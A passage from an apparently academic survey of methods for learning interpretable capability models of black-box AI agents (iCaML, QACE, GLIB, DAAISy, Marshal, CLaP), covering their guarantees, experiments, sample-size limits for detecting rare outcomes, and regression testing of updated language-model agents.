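3. Every capability in the model is realisable. From every raw state that satisfies its preconditions, some sequence of primitive actions leads to its effects.
4. With an unlimited number of random recordings, the probability of discovering every capability that the vocabulary can express is 1, provided that each capability has some chance of appearing in a recording.

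The second result means that the model includes nothing beyond what the evidence supports, and the third means that the user is not given descriptions of things that cannot be done.

The formal definition of realisability requires only that a suitable sequence of keystrokes exists, even if this particular agent would never find it. An agent that searches every possibility will find any such sequence. An agent with a fixed policy may never choose the right keystrokes, yet the capability would still count as realisable under the theorem. Realisability is therefore weaker than the paper's own definition of a capability as something the agent can do with its own planning and learning.

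The fourth result does not specify how many recordings would be enough. If a capability appears in one random recording in a thousand, the probability of missing it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, after 1,000 independent recordings and about 0.7 per cent after 5,000.

iCaML uses its later queries only to complete the descriptions of capabilities it has already seen in the recordings, as the proof of the third theorem makes explicit, so the queries cannot make up for a missing recording. If an agent can do something dangerous but had no reason to do it in the recorded tasks, the finished list will not include it. The list therefore shows what the agent can do, but it is not evidence that the agent can do nothing else.

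### Search agents and policy agents

Verma and colleagues tested iCaML on four small grid games from the General Video Game AI framework, a collection of simple arcade-style games for testing game-playing programs. The first was the Zelda-like game. In Cook-Me-Pasta the player combines ingredients in the right order, in Escape the player pushes blocks into holes to clear a path to some cheese, and in Snowman the player assembles a snowman from three pieces. For each game and grid size, the researchers generated a random level and used the agent's solution as the recording.

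The study compared two types of agent. Search agents answered each query with A*, a standard algorithm that explores possible action sequences until it finds a route to the goal. Policy agents followed fixed rules for which key to press in each state.

| | Search agents | Policy agents |
|---|---|---|
| How they answer a query | Search the possible states | Follow the policy and see where it leads |
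| Number of queries | Fewer in almost all cases | More in almost all cases |
| Time per query | Longer | Shorter |
| Effect of a larger grid | More queries | More queries |

Policy agents needed more queries because they often failed to get from one waypoint to the next. The waypoints come from iCaML's draft model, and the policy may do things in a different order. For example, a policy that always fetches the key before fighting might fail to reach a state where Ganon is dead and the key is still on the floor, even if it can defeat Ganon.

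The experiments support the claim that iCaML can work with agents with different internal designs. But Verma and colleagues wrote the policies by hand, so no agent in the study used a neural network or had learned its behaviour. They also measured only the number of queries and the time per query, and relied on the theorems to show that the descriptions were accurate. Unlike the competition domains, these games have no hidden file in the user's vocabulary to compare the learned model against.

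### Whether people can use the descriptions

Verma and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help people. They recruited 108 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned 54 to each of two groups. Both groups read the rules of the Zelda-like game. One group then read English descriptions, which a program had produced from templates, of the six capabilities that iCaML had learned. The other read descriptions of the five keystrokes.

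The keystroke descriptions were accurate but tedious. In the description for W, Link turns to face up if he is facing another way. If he is already facing up, he moves up unless something blocks the cell above.

Participants chose a short summary for each description, which the survey used from then on to refer to that capability or key. They then answered the same five questions. Each question showed two pictures of the game and asked which sequence would take Link from the first state to the second, with five options. The capability group chose between sequences of capabilities, while the keystroke group chose between strings of a dozen or more keystrokes. A sixth question contained its own answer, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong. They analysed 43 people in the capability group and 41 in the keystroke group. (They report 23 exclusions, although these numbers imply 24.)

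The capability group answered more questions correctly and took less time. The difference in average time was statistically significant for all five questions (p < 0.05). Verma and colleagues do not report a significance test for accuracy.

The extended version also reports how well the 43 people in the capability group summarised the descriptions. All of them chose the right summary for "go next to Ganon", "go next to key", "defeat Ganon" and "open door". For "go next to door", 91 per cent were right and the rest chose "go next to wall". "Pick key" was the hardest, with 84 per cent correct. The other 16 per cent thought it meant "break key", a confusion that would matter to someone about to give the agent an order.

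The study is good evidence that people find capabilities easier to reason with than keystrokes, at least in a simple game whose rules they have just read. But keystrokes are a weak baseline. The capability group had much shorter sequences to check, which by itself would save time, and a manual written by the agent's designer or a few videos of the agent playing might have worked as well. The questions also asked how Link could reach a given state, but the owner of a household robot would often need to know which requests it will fail to carry out.

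### When the vocabulary lacks a word

Verma and colleagues treat the user's vocabulary as given. They suggest that people who work together may already share one, that a company could teach its users a fixed set of terms, or that software could extract a person's concepts from examples. A program can also learn its own predicates. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez showed this in 2018 for agents with a known list of skills, but someone then has to work out what the predicates mean.

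A given vocabulary can omit a fact that a capability depends on. In an invented example, a household robot can lift a water jug when the jug is empty but not when it is full. Its owner's predicates describe whether the jug is on the counter, whether the robot is holding it, whether the gripper is empty and whether the kitchen light is on, but not how much water is in the jug. The robot picked up an empty jug in one of the recorded tasks, so iCaML has a candidate capability that amounts to "lift jug".

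To test this candidate, the sampler has to build complete simulator states, including how much water is in the jug. If it always leaves the jug empty, the robot succeeds whenever the jug is on the counter and the gripper is empty. The finished description then lists only those two conditions, and the owner discovers that it omits the water level when she asks for a full jug at dinner.

Varying the amount of water could produce a different error. Suppose iCaML is testing whether the light matters, and the robot lifts the jug in the query with the light on, when the jug happens to be empty, but fails in the query with the light off, when it happens to be full. The light is the only difference that the predicates can express, so iCaML records "the light is on" as a precondition. The owner then believes a false rule about the light and still has no warning about full jugs.

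A cleverer robot might tip the water onto the floor and then lift the jug. The description would be true, since this robot can end up holding the jug however much water was in it. But the listed effects would not include the wet floor, because no predicate describes it.

The theorems do not cover the first two errors, because no deterministic description in the owner's vocabulary fits the robot. iCaML does not check whether such a description exists. An assessor could get some warning by building several raw states for each abstract query and comparing the robot's answers. If the answers disagreed, the vocabulary might lack a relevant predicate, or the robot's outcomes might vary by chance, and the abstract states alone would not show which. iCaML cannot describe chance outcomes. *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, 2023) and *Discovering and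 Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (2025) address agents whose outcomes vary.

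## Assessing agents whose actions have uncertain outcomes

In Srivastava and Verma's probabilistic version of the door example, the door opens 95 times in 100. The other 5 times, the player loses the key and the game ends. The interrogation algorithm cannot handle this door, because one bad outcome during a test could make it permanently discard a correct entry. If the bad outcome never occurred during testing, the user would get a description that omits the risk.

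*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) presents QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation), a method for assessing agents whose actions have uncertain outcomes. It first learns which outcomes each capability can have, then estimates how likely each outcome is.

QACE drops the assumption of deterministic outcomes but still requires a stationary agent and fully observable states. It also needs the names of the agent's capabilities, which iCaML did not need. *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity*, a workshop paper by Verma and colleagues from the same year, removes the need for names. Their method discovers the capabilities from an initial set of observations, then learns their outcome probabilities by querying.

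### Learning which outcomes are possible

Once probabilities matter, the number of candidate models is infinite, because a door that opens with probability 0.95 and one that opens with probability 0.951 need different models. QACE therefore ignores the probabilities at first. It learns a non-deterministic model, which lists the possible outcomes of each capability and nothing about their frequency. For the door, the effect would be:

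```
  :effect (oneof
            (door_open)
            (and (game-over) (not (has_key))))
```

Like the deterministic method, QACE fills in the description slot by slot and compares three candidates for each slot. Its tests are different because a fixed plan stops working if a step goes wrong. For example, to find out what happens when a café robot puts a can in the dishwasher, an assessor must first have the robot pick up the can. If its grip fails, it can't carry out the rest of the plan.

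QACE gives the agent a policy, which assigns a capability to each state the agent might reach. For example, if a can is on the table and the robot's arm is empty, the robot picks up the can. If it is holding the can away from the dishwasher, it moves to the dishwasher, and once there it puts the can in. If a grip fails, the robot is still in a state that the policy covers, so it tries again.

A policy simulation query has five parts:

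- a starting state
- a policy
- a condition that ends the run, such as "the door is open"
- a limit on the number of steps in each run
- the number of runs, written *η* (eta), which was 5 in the experiments.

The response records whether any run met the stopping condition, along with every state the agent passed through.

To find a policy that separates two candidates, QACE merges them into one planning problem, as before. It then uses a planner built for uncertain outcomes to find a policy that leads to a disagreement between the candidates whichever outcomes occur. If a step can fail any number of times, this can work only if we assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed.

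To test opening the door, QACE might start the player next to the closed door with the key and repeat the action five times. If the door opens in four runs and the game ends in the fifth, QACE records both outcomes, because one run is enough to show that an outcome is possible.

Five runs are not always enough to rule out bad luck. If a gripper fails 80 per cent of the time, and each failure leaves everything unchanged, it will fail all five attempts with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. An assessor who can see only the resulting states cannot distinguish this from an unmet precondition.

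QACE also needs states in which each capability works. Once it has learned part of the model, it explores by executing capabilities only where their learned preconditions hold, and it keeps a pool of the states it reaches. In the worst case it has to search at random, which can take exponential time.

### Estimating the probabilities

QACE estimates each probability by counting. If the agent opened the door 100 times and the game ended on 6 of those attempts, the estimate is 0.06. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed results most probable. QACE needs no new queries for this, because it has stored all the earlier runs.

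To count outcomes, the assessor must be able to tell which one occurred. Verma and colleagues call a capability's outcomes identifiable if there is at least one state from which each outcome leads to a recognisably different result. The door meets this condition when it starts closed. A hypothetical robot that carries a jug to the table may or may not spill water on the way. If the floor starts dry, the two outcomes look different, but if it is already wet, they look the same.

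The convergence proof uses only samples from states where the outcomes can be told apart. The main text states the counting rule without this filter, so an assessor who included the wet-floor runs would underestimate the chance of a spill.

The counts for each capability also combine results from every state in which the agent used it. This is correct if, as assumed, an outcome has the same probability wherever the preconditions hold. If a robot drops 1 plate in 100 from a dry counter and 1 in 5 from a wet one, the combined drop rate depends on how often each counter appeared in the tests.

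### Soundness, completeness and convergence

Verma and colleagues prove two theorems, the first of which concerns the non-deterministic model. A model is sound if every transition it allows can really happen, and complete if it allows every transition that can really happen. They assume that some set of predicates can express the agent's true behaviour. If the user's vocabulary is part of that set, the learned model is sound. If the vocabulary is the whole set, the model is also complete.

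In the tutorial's example, the description of the door uses the predicate "game-over", but the list of four predicates used to count candidate models leaves it out. With only those four, an assessor could learn that the player sometimes loses the key. The resulting description would be true, but the user would not learn from it that the game ends.

Completeness also requires every possible outcome to occur during the tests, a condition the theorem does not state. According to the proof, QACE examines every predicate in every slot, but it cannot record an outcome it has never seen. Five runs have a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) of missing the door's bad outcome. The appendix comes closer to stating this condition, with its description of QACE learning the possible effects from a finite number of "representative" interactions.

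The second theorem shows that the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as *η* goes to infinity. It requires a sound and complete non-deterministic model, a vocabulary that matches the true one, identifiable outcomes and independent samples. It does not bound the error after a given number of runs.

### Five simulated agents

Verma and colleagues tested QACE on five agents. The numbers of predicates and capabilities come from their appendix.

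| Agent | What it does | Predicates | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café server robot | Carries food and clears tables | 5 | 4 |
| Warehouse robot | Stacks boxes, which it may destroy | 8 | 4 |
| Driving agent | Drives between places and repairs flat tyres | 4 | 2 |
| First responder robot | Treats victims and responds to fires | 13 | 10 |
| Elevator control agent | Operates several lifts | 12 | 10 |

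Four of the five agents are based on problems from the International Planning Competition. The fifth, a café server, is the most realistic. It is a simulated Fetch robot, a commercial mobile robot with an arm. It uses task and motion planning, in which one part of the software chooses steps such as "pick up the can" and another works out the arm movements. The simulator represents each object by continuous values for position and rotation, while the user's vocabulary has predicates such as "the arm is empty". The functions that translate between the two came from the robot's own planning system, so an outside assessor would have to obtain or write them.

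The main measure of accuracy was variational distance. Verma and colleagues generate a test set *D* of transitions from the true model *T′*, each consisting of a state *s*, a capability *c* and the next state *s′*. They then average the gap between the true probability of each transition and the probability in the learned model *M*:

δ(*T′*, *M*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ |P_*T′*(*s′* | *s*, *c*) − P_*M*(*s′* | *s*, *c*)|

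The result was approximately zero for all five agents. This is strong evidence that QACE can recover models of this kind, but the measure is not very sensitive to rare outcomes. A model in which the door has a 0.90 chance of opening and a 0.10 chance of ending the game is 0.05 from the truth, and so is a model in which the door always opens. The user would much prefer the model that includes the danger. If the bad outcome had a probability of 0.001, leaving it out would add only 0.001 to the distance.

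The experiments showed little of this problem. The rarest outcome in the capability descriptions that Verma and colleagues print has a probability of 0.1.

They also compared QACE with GLIB, a method that explores by setting itself random goals, on four agents. They left out the café robot because its planning system was incompatible with GLIB. They ran each method 30 times on each agent, with a limit of four hours. GLIB learns a set of rules for each capability instead of a single description, so the exact formula does not apply. They instead drew 3,500 transitions from the true model and counted how often an outcome sampled from the learned model differed from the real one. This score is above zero even for a perfect model. For the door, two independent draws from the true probabilities would differ 9.5 per cent of the time.

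QACE learned its final model much faster than GLIB for three of the four agents. It needed at most 4 per cent of the samples that the better-sampled version of GLIB took before its accuracy levelled off. Verma and colleagues report that GLIB was slightly better on the warehouse robot, and attribute this to the robot having only two capabilities, one of them deterministic. But according to their appendix, the warehouse robot has four capabilities and it is the driving agent that fits this description, so they may have confused the two.

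Each method learned from a single training problem with at most seven objects, and the test problems had twice as many. QACE's models remained accurate, while GLIB's were less accurate for the more complex agents. The models can transfer to larger problems because the same description applies to any number of objects.

This result is useful because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects. But the larger problems had the same predicates, capabilities and probabilities as the small one, so the result does not show whether a description learned in a tidy kitchen would hold in a crowded one, where a robot may knock things over more often.

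### How GLIB explores and why it needs more data

Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2020), in *GLIB*, designed their method for an agent that learns how its world works without any task to perform. The name stands for goal-literal babbling, after the way infants babble, and a literal is a basic fact such as "the robot is at the door". GLIB repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a random goal made of a few facts that have never appeared together, and an action to try on reaching it.
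2. Use the current model, however faulty, to plan a route to the goal.
3. Carry out the plan and the chosen action, and correct the model with the results.
4. If several goals in a row yield no plan, take a random action.

In one example from Chitnis and colleagues, an agent in a building with locked rooms wrongly concludes from a single move that it can move anywhere. It later sets itself the goal of reaching and picking up a key, and succeeds. Then it plans a move into a locked room, fails, and learns that rooms have to be unlocked first. Chitnis and colleagues argue that a failed plan is useful because it shows where the model is wrong. The harmful mistake is a model in which no goal seems reachable, and the agent takes random actions to escape it.

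The goals can be specific ("the robot is in cell 3-3") or general ("the robot is in a cell with a key"). Specific goals (GLIB-G) can make exploration slow, because the agent treats every cell as new. General goals (GLIB-L) can run out early. In a driving world with few predicates, the agent soon saw almost every pair of general facts and had no goals left to try.

Chitnis and colleagues prove that GLIB's model converges to the true one with probability 1. The proof requires that random behaviour would keep returning to every reachable state, that the learner's estimates converge with enough data, that the planner returns only plans with some minimum chance of success under the current model, and that the reachable transitions are enough to determine the model. Like QACE's convergence theorem, the result does not specify how many samples are needed.

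GLIB did better than earlier exploration methods in all six worlds that Chitnis and colleagues tried, and in some it needed up to a hundred times less data. But it chooses goals because they are new, whether or not they would reduce uncertainty in the model. QACE instead starts with two candidate models and looks for a test where they predict different outcomes. Verma and colleagues found that GLIB-G could get stuck with a wrong model and keep making and following the same plan, while GLIB-L spent so long choosing goals on the complex agents that it ran out of time after a few samples.

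Feng, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning*, found the same weakness without QACE, in a deterministic world. Their Baking-Large domain has up to 2,523 possible actions and about 1,600 basic facts, and baking two soufflés can take more than 26 preparatory steps. GLIB performed badly there because random actions rarely produce a new effect and random goals rarely expose a wrong precondition.

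Feng and colleagues got much better results by starting with a demonstration of each distinct effect and then choosing goals that target errors in the preconditions. But an oracle that knew the true model supplied both the demonstrations and the goals, and an assessor of a black-box agent has no such oracle. QACE's distinguishing queries serve a similar purpose without an oracle, but Feng and colleagues did not test QACE, so its performance in a world of that size is unknown.

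### How many trials a rare outcome takes

Choosing tests well reduces the number of states an assessor has to visit, but does not make a rare outcome appear sooner once the agent is in the right state. If an outcome has probability *p*, the chance of missing it in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To see it at least once with 95 per cent confidence, the assessor needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 0.05 or less.

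Estimating the probability of an outcome usually takes more trials than observing it once. Under Hoeffding's bound, the chance that an estimate from *n* trials is wrong by *ε* or more is at most 2e^(−2*nε*²), whatever the true probability. Setting both *ε* and this maximum chance to 0.05 gives *n* ≥ ln(40)/0.005, or 738 trials.

| Aim, with 95 per cent confidence | Independent trials |
|---|---|
| See a 5 per cent outcome at least once | 59 |
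| See a 1 per cent outcome at least once | 299 |
| See a 0.1 per cent outcome at least once | 2,995 |
| Estimate one probability to within 0.05 | 738 |

Verma and colleagues say that QACE collects at least 2 × |*P*| × *η* samples for each capability, where |*P*| is the number of predicates. For the door, with five predicates (including "game-over") and *η* = 5, that is 50 samples. Even if the agent tried the door in all 50, there would be an 8 per cent chance of never seeing the game end. In practice, some samples come from states where the agent cannot try the door, and these give no information about the outcomes.

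By the same formula, the minimum for the five test agents ranges from 40 to 130 samples per capability. QACE may collect more than the minimum, and an assessor can increase *η*. But with 130 samples, an assessor can expect to see an outcome, at the same confidence, only if its probability is about 2.3 per cent or more.

An accuracy of 0.05 is also too coarse for rare harms. If the true probability is 0.001, an estimate of zero is well within that margin. Estimating the probability to within 0.0005 takes about 15,000 trials by the usual normal approximation, and over 7 million by Hoeffding's bound, which does not account for the outcome's rarity.

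These counts apply to one capability in one state. For a robot with ten capabilities and 100 relevant states for each, an assessor needs about 3 million trials to catch any side effect that occurs 0.1 per cent of the time. Pooling the results across states reduces this to about 30,000, provided the probabilities are the same in every state.

Pooling trials from different states can hide a dangerous side effect if its probability varies between them. Suppose a side effect has a 5 per cent chance in one of 100 states and never happens in the others. If trials are spread evenly, its pooled probability is 0.05 per cent, and the assessor needs about 6,000 trials of that capability for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The capability description would then list a tiny risk in all 100 states, although the risk is serious in one and absent from the rest. Testing the affected state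 separately would take only 59 trials for the same chance of detection, but the assessor would need a reason to suspect that state.

The confidence level also applies to each outcome separately. If ten capabilities each have their own side effect that occurs 5 per cent of the time, 59 trials of each capability will reveal all ten side effects only about 61 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent takes 103 trials of each.

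A fast simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, whereas a real robot that takes a minute per attempt would need about 50 hours to complete 2,995. But running more simulated trials won't reveal a side effect that the simulator omits or correct an inaccurate rate in it.

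## Reassessing an agent after it has changed

A household robot's capability model may be out of date after a software update. With the interrogation algorithm or QACE, the assessor would have to start again, which wastes effort if the update changed only one of ten instructions.

Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, present a more efficient method called DAAISy (Differential Assessment of AI Systems). It uses the old model and a short recording of the updated agent at work to identify which entries in the model may be out of date, then questions the agent only about those entries.

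One example is a rover that used to collect rock samples with a half-charged battery and now needs a full one. Mission planners who didn't know about the change would keep asking for samples it could not collect.

DAAISy still requires deterministic outcomes, full observability and a list of the agent's instructions. The old and new models must also use the same predicates. If the update adds an instruction, the assessor can put it into the old model with empty conditions and effects.

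### Gained abilities

In Srivastava and Verma's tutorial, a robot travels between a lab, a factory, a warehouse and an airport. To see how DAAISy works, suppose the passage from the lab to the warehouse is dark and the others are lit. According to the old model, the robot can use only lit passages. After the update, the recording shows the robot going straight from the lab to the warehouse, which is impossible under the old model.

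DAAISy looks at whether each fact was true before and after the action. Only some entries in the model are compatible with each combination:

| Before | After | Entries that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Must be true; becomes true; not mentioned |
| True | False | Must be true and becomes false; becomes false |
| False | True | Must be false and becomes true; becomes true |
| False | False | Must be false; becomes false; not mentioned |

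"The passage is lit" was false before and after the move. The old entry, "must be true", is not in the last row of the table, so DAAISy marks it as suspect. Three possibilities remain: the robot needs darkness, the move leaves the passage dark, or the light makes no difference.

If the recording also shows the robot using a passage that was lit and stayed lit, the first row applies as well. Only "not mentioned" appears in both rows, so DAAISy can correct the entry without querying the robot. If the recording doesn't show this, DAAISy needs a query in a lit passage.

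### Lost abilities

Now suppose instead that the old model allows the robot to use any passage, but the robot has been unable to cross a dark one since the update. The recording shows it going from the lab to the factory and then to the warehouse. The old model allows both moves, so the check in the table finds nothing wrong.

This is a general problem, because a recording of successful actions does not show what the agent can no longer do. DAAISy avoids it by having the assessor put the agent into an "optimal planning mode", in which the agent always uses the fewest possible steps. DAAISy then plans the same journey with the old model and gets a one-step plan, whereas the robot took two steps. A robot that plans optimally would have taken the direct route if it could, so something in the old plan no longer works.

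Any part of an optimal plan is also optimal, so DAAISy can make this comparison for every pair of states in the recording. A ten-step recording contains 45 stretches of two or more steps, and each one might reveal a lost ability.

DAAISy next finds the first action where the two plans differ, here the move from the lab to the warehouse. This difference doesn't show which condition or effect of the move has changed, so DAAISy marks all of them. A gained ability usually takes less work to investigate, because the check in the table identifies particular entries.

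DAAISy then uses queries to settle the marked entries one by one. If the action appears in the recording, DAAISy takes a state in which it worked, removes the suspect fact and has the agent try again. For example, the robot starts in the lab with the light off in the passage to the factory. It stays where it is, so having the light on must now be a precondition. If the action is not in the recording, DAAISy uses a planner to find a query, as the interrogation algorithm does.

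### When the shortest-plan argument fails

Nayyar and colleagues argue that the first action in the agent's old plan that differs from its new plan must have changed, because the agent either can no longer perform it or no longer gets the same result. This does not follow if the change affects a later action in the old plan.

Suppose the old plan was to drive to the stairs and climb them. The updated robot can still drive to the stairs but can't climb them, so it takes a longer route by a ramp. The plans first differ at the drive to the stairs. DAAISy would mark "drive", find that it had not changed, and leave the outdated description of "climb" in the model. A poster on the method, *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava), makes the weaker claim that some of the actions in the old plan have changed, which is correct. Marking every action in the old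 plan would avoid the error but take more queries.

A lost ability can also go unnoticed if the agent has another route of the same length. If the robot had two routes to the warehouse, each taking two steps, and lost one of them, its plans would stay the same length.

An agent that does not plan optimally causes false alarms. It may take a detour because it prefers a quicker route with more steps, or because its planner is poor. DAAISy would then query it about an action that had not changed. The answers would confirm the old entries, so the only harm would be the wasted queries. But if the agent often took detours, DAAISy would mark most of the model for querying and save few queries. Many agents have no mode in which they plan optimally, including any whose neural network chooses each action directly. For these agents, DAAISy can still detect gained abilities, because that does not depend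 on optimal planning.

### What reassessment costs

Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy on six planning-competition domains. They used the competition model as the updated agent and made the "old" model by altering entries at random. For each domain, DAAISy had one recording of ten actions, which the agent produced with an optimal planner.

The table shows the average number of queries when half of the model had changed. The last column gives the from-scratch counts in the 2021 paper by Verma and colleagues.

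| Domain | Slots | DAAISy | From scratch, to the same accuracy | From scratch, 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 6.5 | 15 | 17 |
| Miconic | 36 | 7.7 | 32 | 39 |
| Satellite | 50 | 9.0 | 34 | 41 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 11.4 | 40 | 48 |
| Termes | 134 | 27.0 | 115 | 134 |
| Rovers | 402 | 61.0 | 316 | 370 |

DAAISy needed 43 per cent as many queries as starting from scratch for Gripper, the smallest domain, and 19 per cent for Rovers, the largest. It needed more queries when the agent had changed more, because it had more suspect entries to check.

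The two from-scratch columns differ because the interrogation algorithm only had to match DAAISy's accuracy in the 2022 comparison, whereas in 2021 it continued until the model was correct. The slot counts are also lower than in the 2021 paper because Nayyar and colleagues count only the predicates that fit each action's parameters. If the query counts are comparable, a correct model of Rovers takes 370 queries, and DAAISy's 61 queries produce a partly correct one.

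DAAISy's accuracy depended on how much the agent had changed. For Gripper and Blocksworld, its models were nearly accurate when up to 40 per cent of the entries had changed. When more than half had changed, accuracy was at least 70 per cent in five of the six domains. Even when every entry in the old model was wrong, DAAISy got at least half right in all six domains.

These are large improvements on the old models, but a user may still be unable to rely on the results. A chart in Srivastava and Verma's tutorial, apparently for Termes, shows an accuracy of about 0.9 after 21 queries. That would leave about 13 of the 134 slots wrong, spread over seven actions. Some of the errors could be missing preconditions.

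### Changes that the recording misses

The errors come from changes that do not appear in the recording. DAAISy correctly determines every entry it marks, but it marks an entry only if something in the recording conflicts with the old model. If an update weakens a robot's grip and the recording shows the robot only moving between rooms, the old description of "pick up" stays in the model.

Nayyar and colleagues prove that the new model is consistent with the recording and with the agent's answers. They also point out that some finite set of observations would make the model completely correct. But the assessor cannot tell whether a given recording contains that set.

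Spot checks would provide some protection. If 10 per cent of the unmarked entries had changed, checking 29 of them at random would find at least one change about 95 per cent of the time. The assessor could then start from scratch. A single changed entry would be much harder to find this way.

### Marshal

DAAISy assumes that the agent changed once, before the assessment. *Maintaining Evolving Domain Models* (Bryce, Benton and Boldt, 2016) describes an earlier system, Marshal, which is designed for continuing changes. Marshal questions a human expert and updates a planning program's model to match what the expert currently believes about the domain.

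The motivating case comes from the International Space Station. One task used nitrogen from a tank, and another checked the tank for leaks, which required closing its valves. The flight controllers knew that the two tasks could not overlap, but the planners' software did not include this rule. The planners happened to avoid the conflict several times before they produced a plan that failed. Given the same history, Marshal could suggest the missing precondition and ask the user to confirm it.

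Marshal uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses at the whole model (the particles) and revises them as evidence arrives. It repeats four steps:

1. Ask the user about one entry, such as whether a particular fact is a precondition of an action. Marshal prefers questions whose answers would best settle whether the user's latest plan is valid.
2. Alter the guesses to allow for changes in the domain.
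3. Weight each guess by how well it fits the new evidence. Marshal gives the evidence a likelihood of 0.99 if the guess agrees with it and 0.01 if it does not.
4. Draw a new set of guesses, with the heavily weighted ones most likely to survive.

Unlike DAAISy, Marshal does not permanently rule out an entry that conflicts with one piece of evidence, so it can recover from a user's mistake or follow a change that is later reversed.

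How well this works depends on the kind of change Marshal assumes in the second step. Bryce and colleagues compared five methods. The simplest assumes that nothing changes unless the user says so. The second assumes that one randomly chosen entry changes at a time. The third, a more elaborate version of the second, favours changes that are common in planning models, such as an action making its own precondition false, and repairs guesses that cannot explain the user's plans. The other two are variants of the second and third that also apply each change to all similar objects.

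The tests used four competition domains and a simulated user whose beliefs changed six times. After each change, the user supplied 108 plans and answered up to three questions about each one. Marshal then estimated the probability that each of 28 test plans was valid.

Assuming no change generally gave the largest errors. The elaborate assumption, applied to all similar objects, gave the best results. Asking more questions either reduced the errors or made no difference, and the benefit seemed to grow with the number of particles. On one domain, Marshal ran out of memory with more than 128 particles.

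One of the five methods produced the least accurate models but predicted fairly well which plans were valid. It randomly changed whole groups of similar entries, and some of these changes were wrong but still explained the plans.

At three questions per plan, the user would have to answer 1,944 questions, which is a lot to ask of a person. Nayyar and colleagues mainly object that this approach needs someone who can point out the model's errors. A black-box robot cannot do that, and neither can its owner, who is still trying to find out what has changed.

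### An agent that learns during the assessment

DAAISy's guarantee requires all the observations and answers to come from the same version of the agent. Suppose a robot fails to cross a dark passage in the morning and learns to cross it by the afternoon. A model built from answers given at both times may not describe either version.

The assessor could avoid this by testing a frozen copy, but the results might not apply to the robot that continues to learn.

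*Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (Karia, Verma and colleagues, 2024) covers a closely related problem, in which an agent learns a model of its environment while the environment may be changing. Its method, CLaP (Continual Learning and Planning), extends QACE, so it can also handle uncertain outcomes.

CLaP compares the result of every action with its current model, including actions that are part of a query. If the result contradicts the model, CLaP marks the entries involved and designs new queries to relearn them. It can therefore correct a model while still learning it.

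A change in probabilities needs a different check, because each individual outcome may still be possible. CLaP uses Pearson's chi-square test, which compares how often each outcome occurred with how often the model predicts it:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose the model gives a door a 0.95 chance of opening, but the door opens only 102 times in 120 attempts. The model predicts 114 successes and 6 failures, so χ² = 12²/114 + 12²/6, or about 25. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, so CLaP would discard the old probabilities and estimate new ones. CLaP runs the test only after more than 100 observations of the action, so an increase in a rare failure may go unnoticed for some time.

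Karia and colleagues tested CLaP on four domains, with five tasks in each and 100,000 simulator steps per task. Between tasks, they changed the conditions or effects of one randomly chosen action. CLaP generally completed more tasks than a version of QACE that relearned the whole model whenever it detected a change. In the Elevators domain, that version used up its steps relearning actions that the task did not need. In Tireworld, which has only two actions, CLaP had little advantage.

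The Tireworld result and DAAISy's smaller saving on Gripper suggest that reassessing an agent from scratch is reasonable when the model is small, but neither Nayyar and colleagues nor Karia and colleagues give a rule for when to do so.

In a separate test with two levers, the first lever's success rate fell from 80 to 10 per cent and the second's rose from 20 to 90 per cent. CLaP switched to the second lever and reached the goal about 1,550 times in 2,000 steps. The version of QACE kept using the first lever and reached the goal about 950 times.

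These experiments provide little evidence about changes in the middle of learning, because the environment changed only at the end of each 100,000-step task. CLaP also relearns mainly what its current task requires. That is sensible for an agent performing a task, but an assessor also needs to know about new side effects of actions the task does not involve.

### Rerunning tests on updated language-model agents

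Developers who build on language models also have to reassess their systems after updates. They usually have no capability model to revise, so they rerun a set of tests. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests, to be rerun whenever the language model, prompts or document collection changes significantly. These tests check for failures such as new factual errors and weaker refusals, but allow answers to be worded differently. *ReCatcher* (2025) applies regression testing to code-writing models after fine-tuning, after merging with another model, and between releases.

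A frozen test set detects lost abilities easily, because a test that used to pass now fails. It can detect a gained ability only if it already includes a task that the old version failed. DAAISy's strength is detecting gained abilities, which it can do from any recording that shows them.

Running every test after every update is expensive, and it is hard to know which ones to skip. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one organisation's agent, points out that developers cannot tell directly from a change to such an agent which test questions the change affects. The study estimates the agent's full score from past results and part of a new run. It measures how accurate these estimates are, but not how often they miss a regression. A total score can also stay the same when an agent loses one ability and gains another.

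*CASPER* (2026) is closer to DAAISy. It divides the tests into groups and first runs those on which a change is most likely to have harmed the agent's performance. Its evaluation covers only agents that fix software problems.

*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares 13 ways of choosing tests with random selection and with a method that uses the results of earlier agents. The method based on earlier results favours tasks of medium difficulty, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to rank them. This may be a poor way to find regressions, because it can leave out tasks that every earlier version could do, and users need to know if an updated agent fails one of them.

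A failed test may not mean that the agent has changed. *Chronicle* (2026) explains that rerunning an agent rarely reproduces its earlier behaviour, because a language model's output can vary even at its most deterministic setting, the outside information that the agent reads may have changed, and the agent may retry a step a different number of times. *Chronicle* therefore records a failed run and replays parts of it while testing new code in the other parts. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, full replay reproduced each run exactly in 20 repetitions. Replay is useful for checking a repair to the surrounding software, but it cannot reveal a change in the language model if the model's replies come from the recording.

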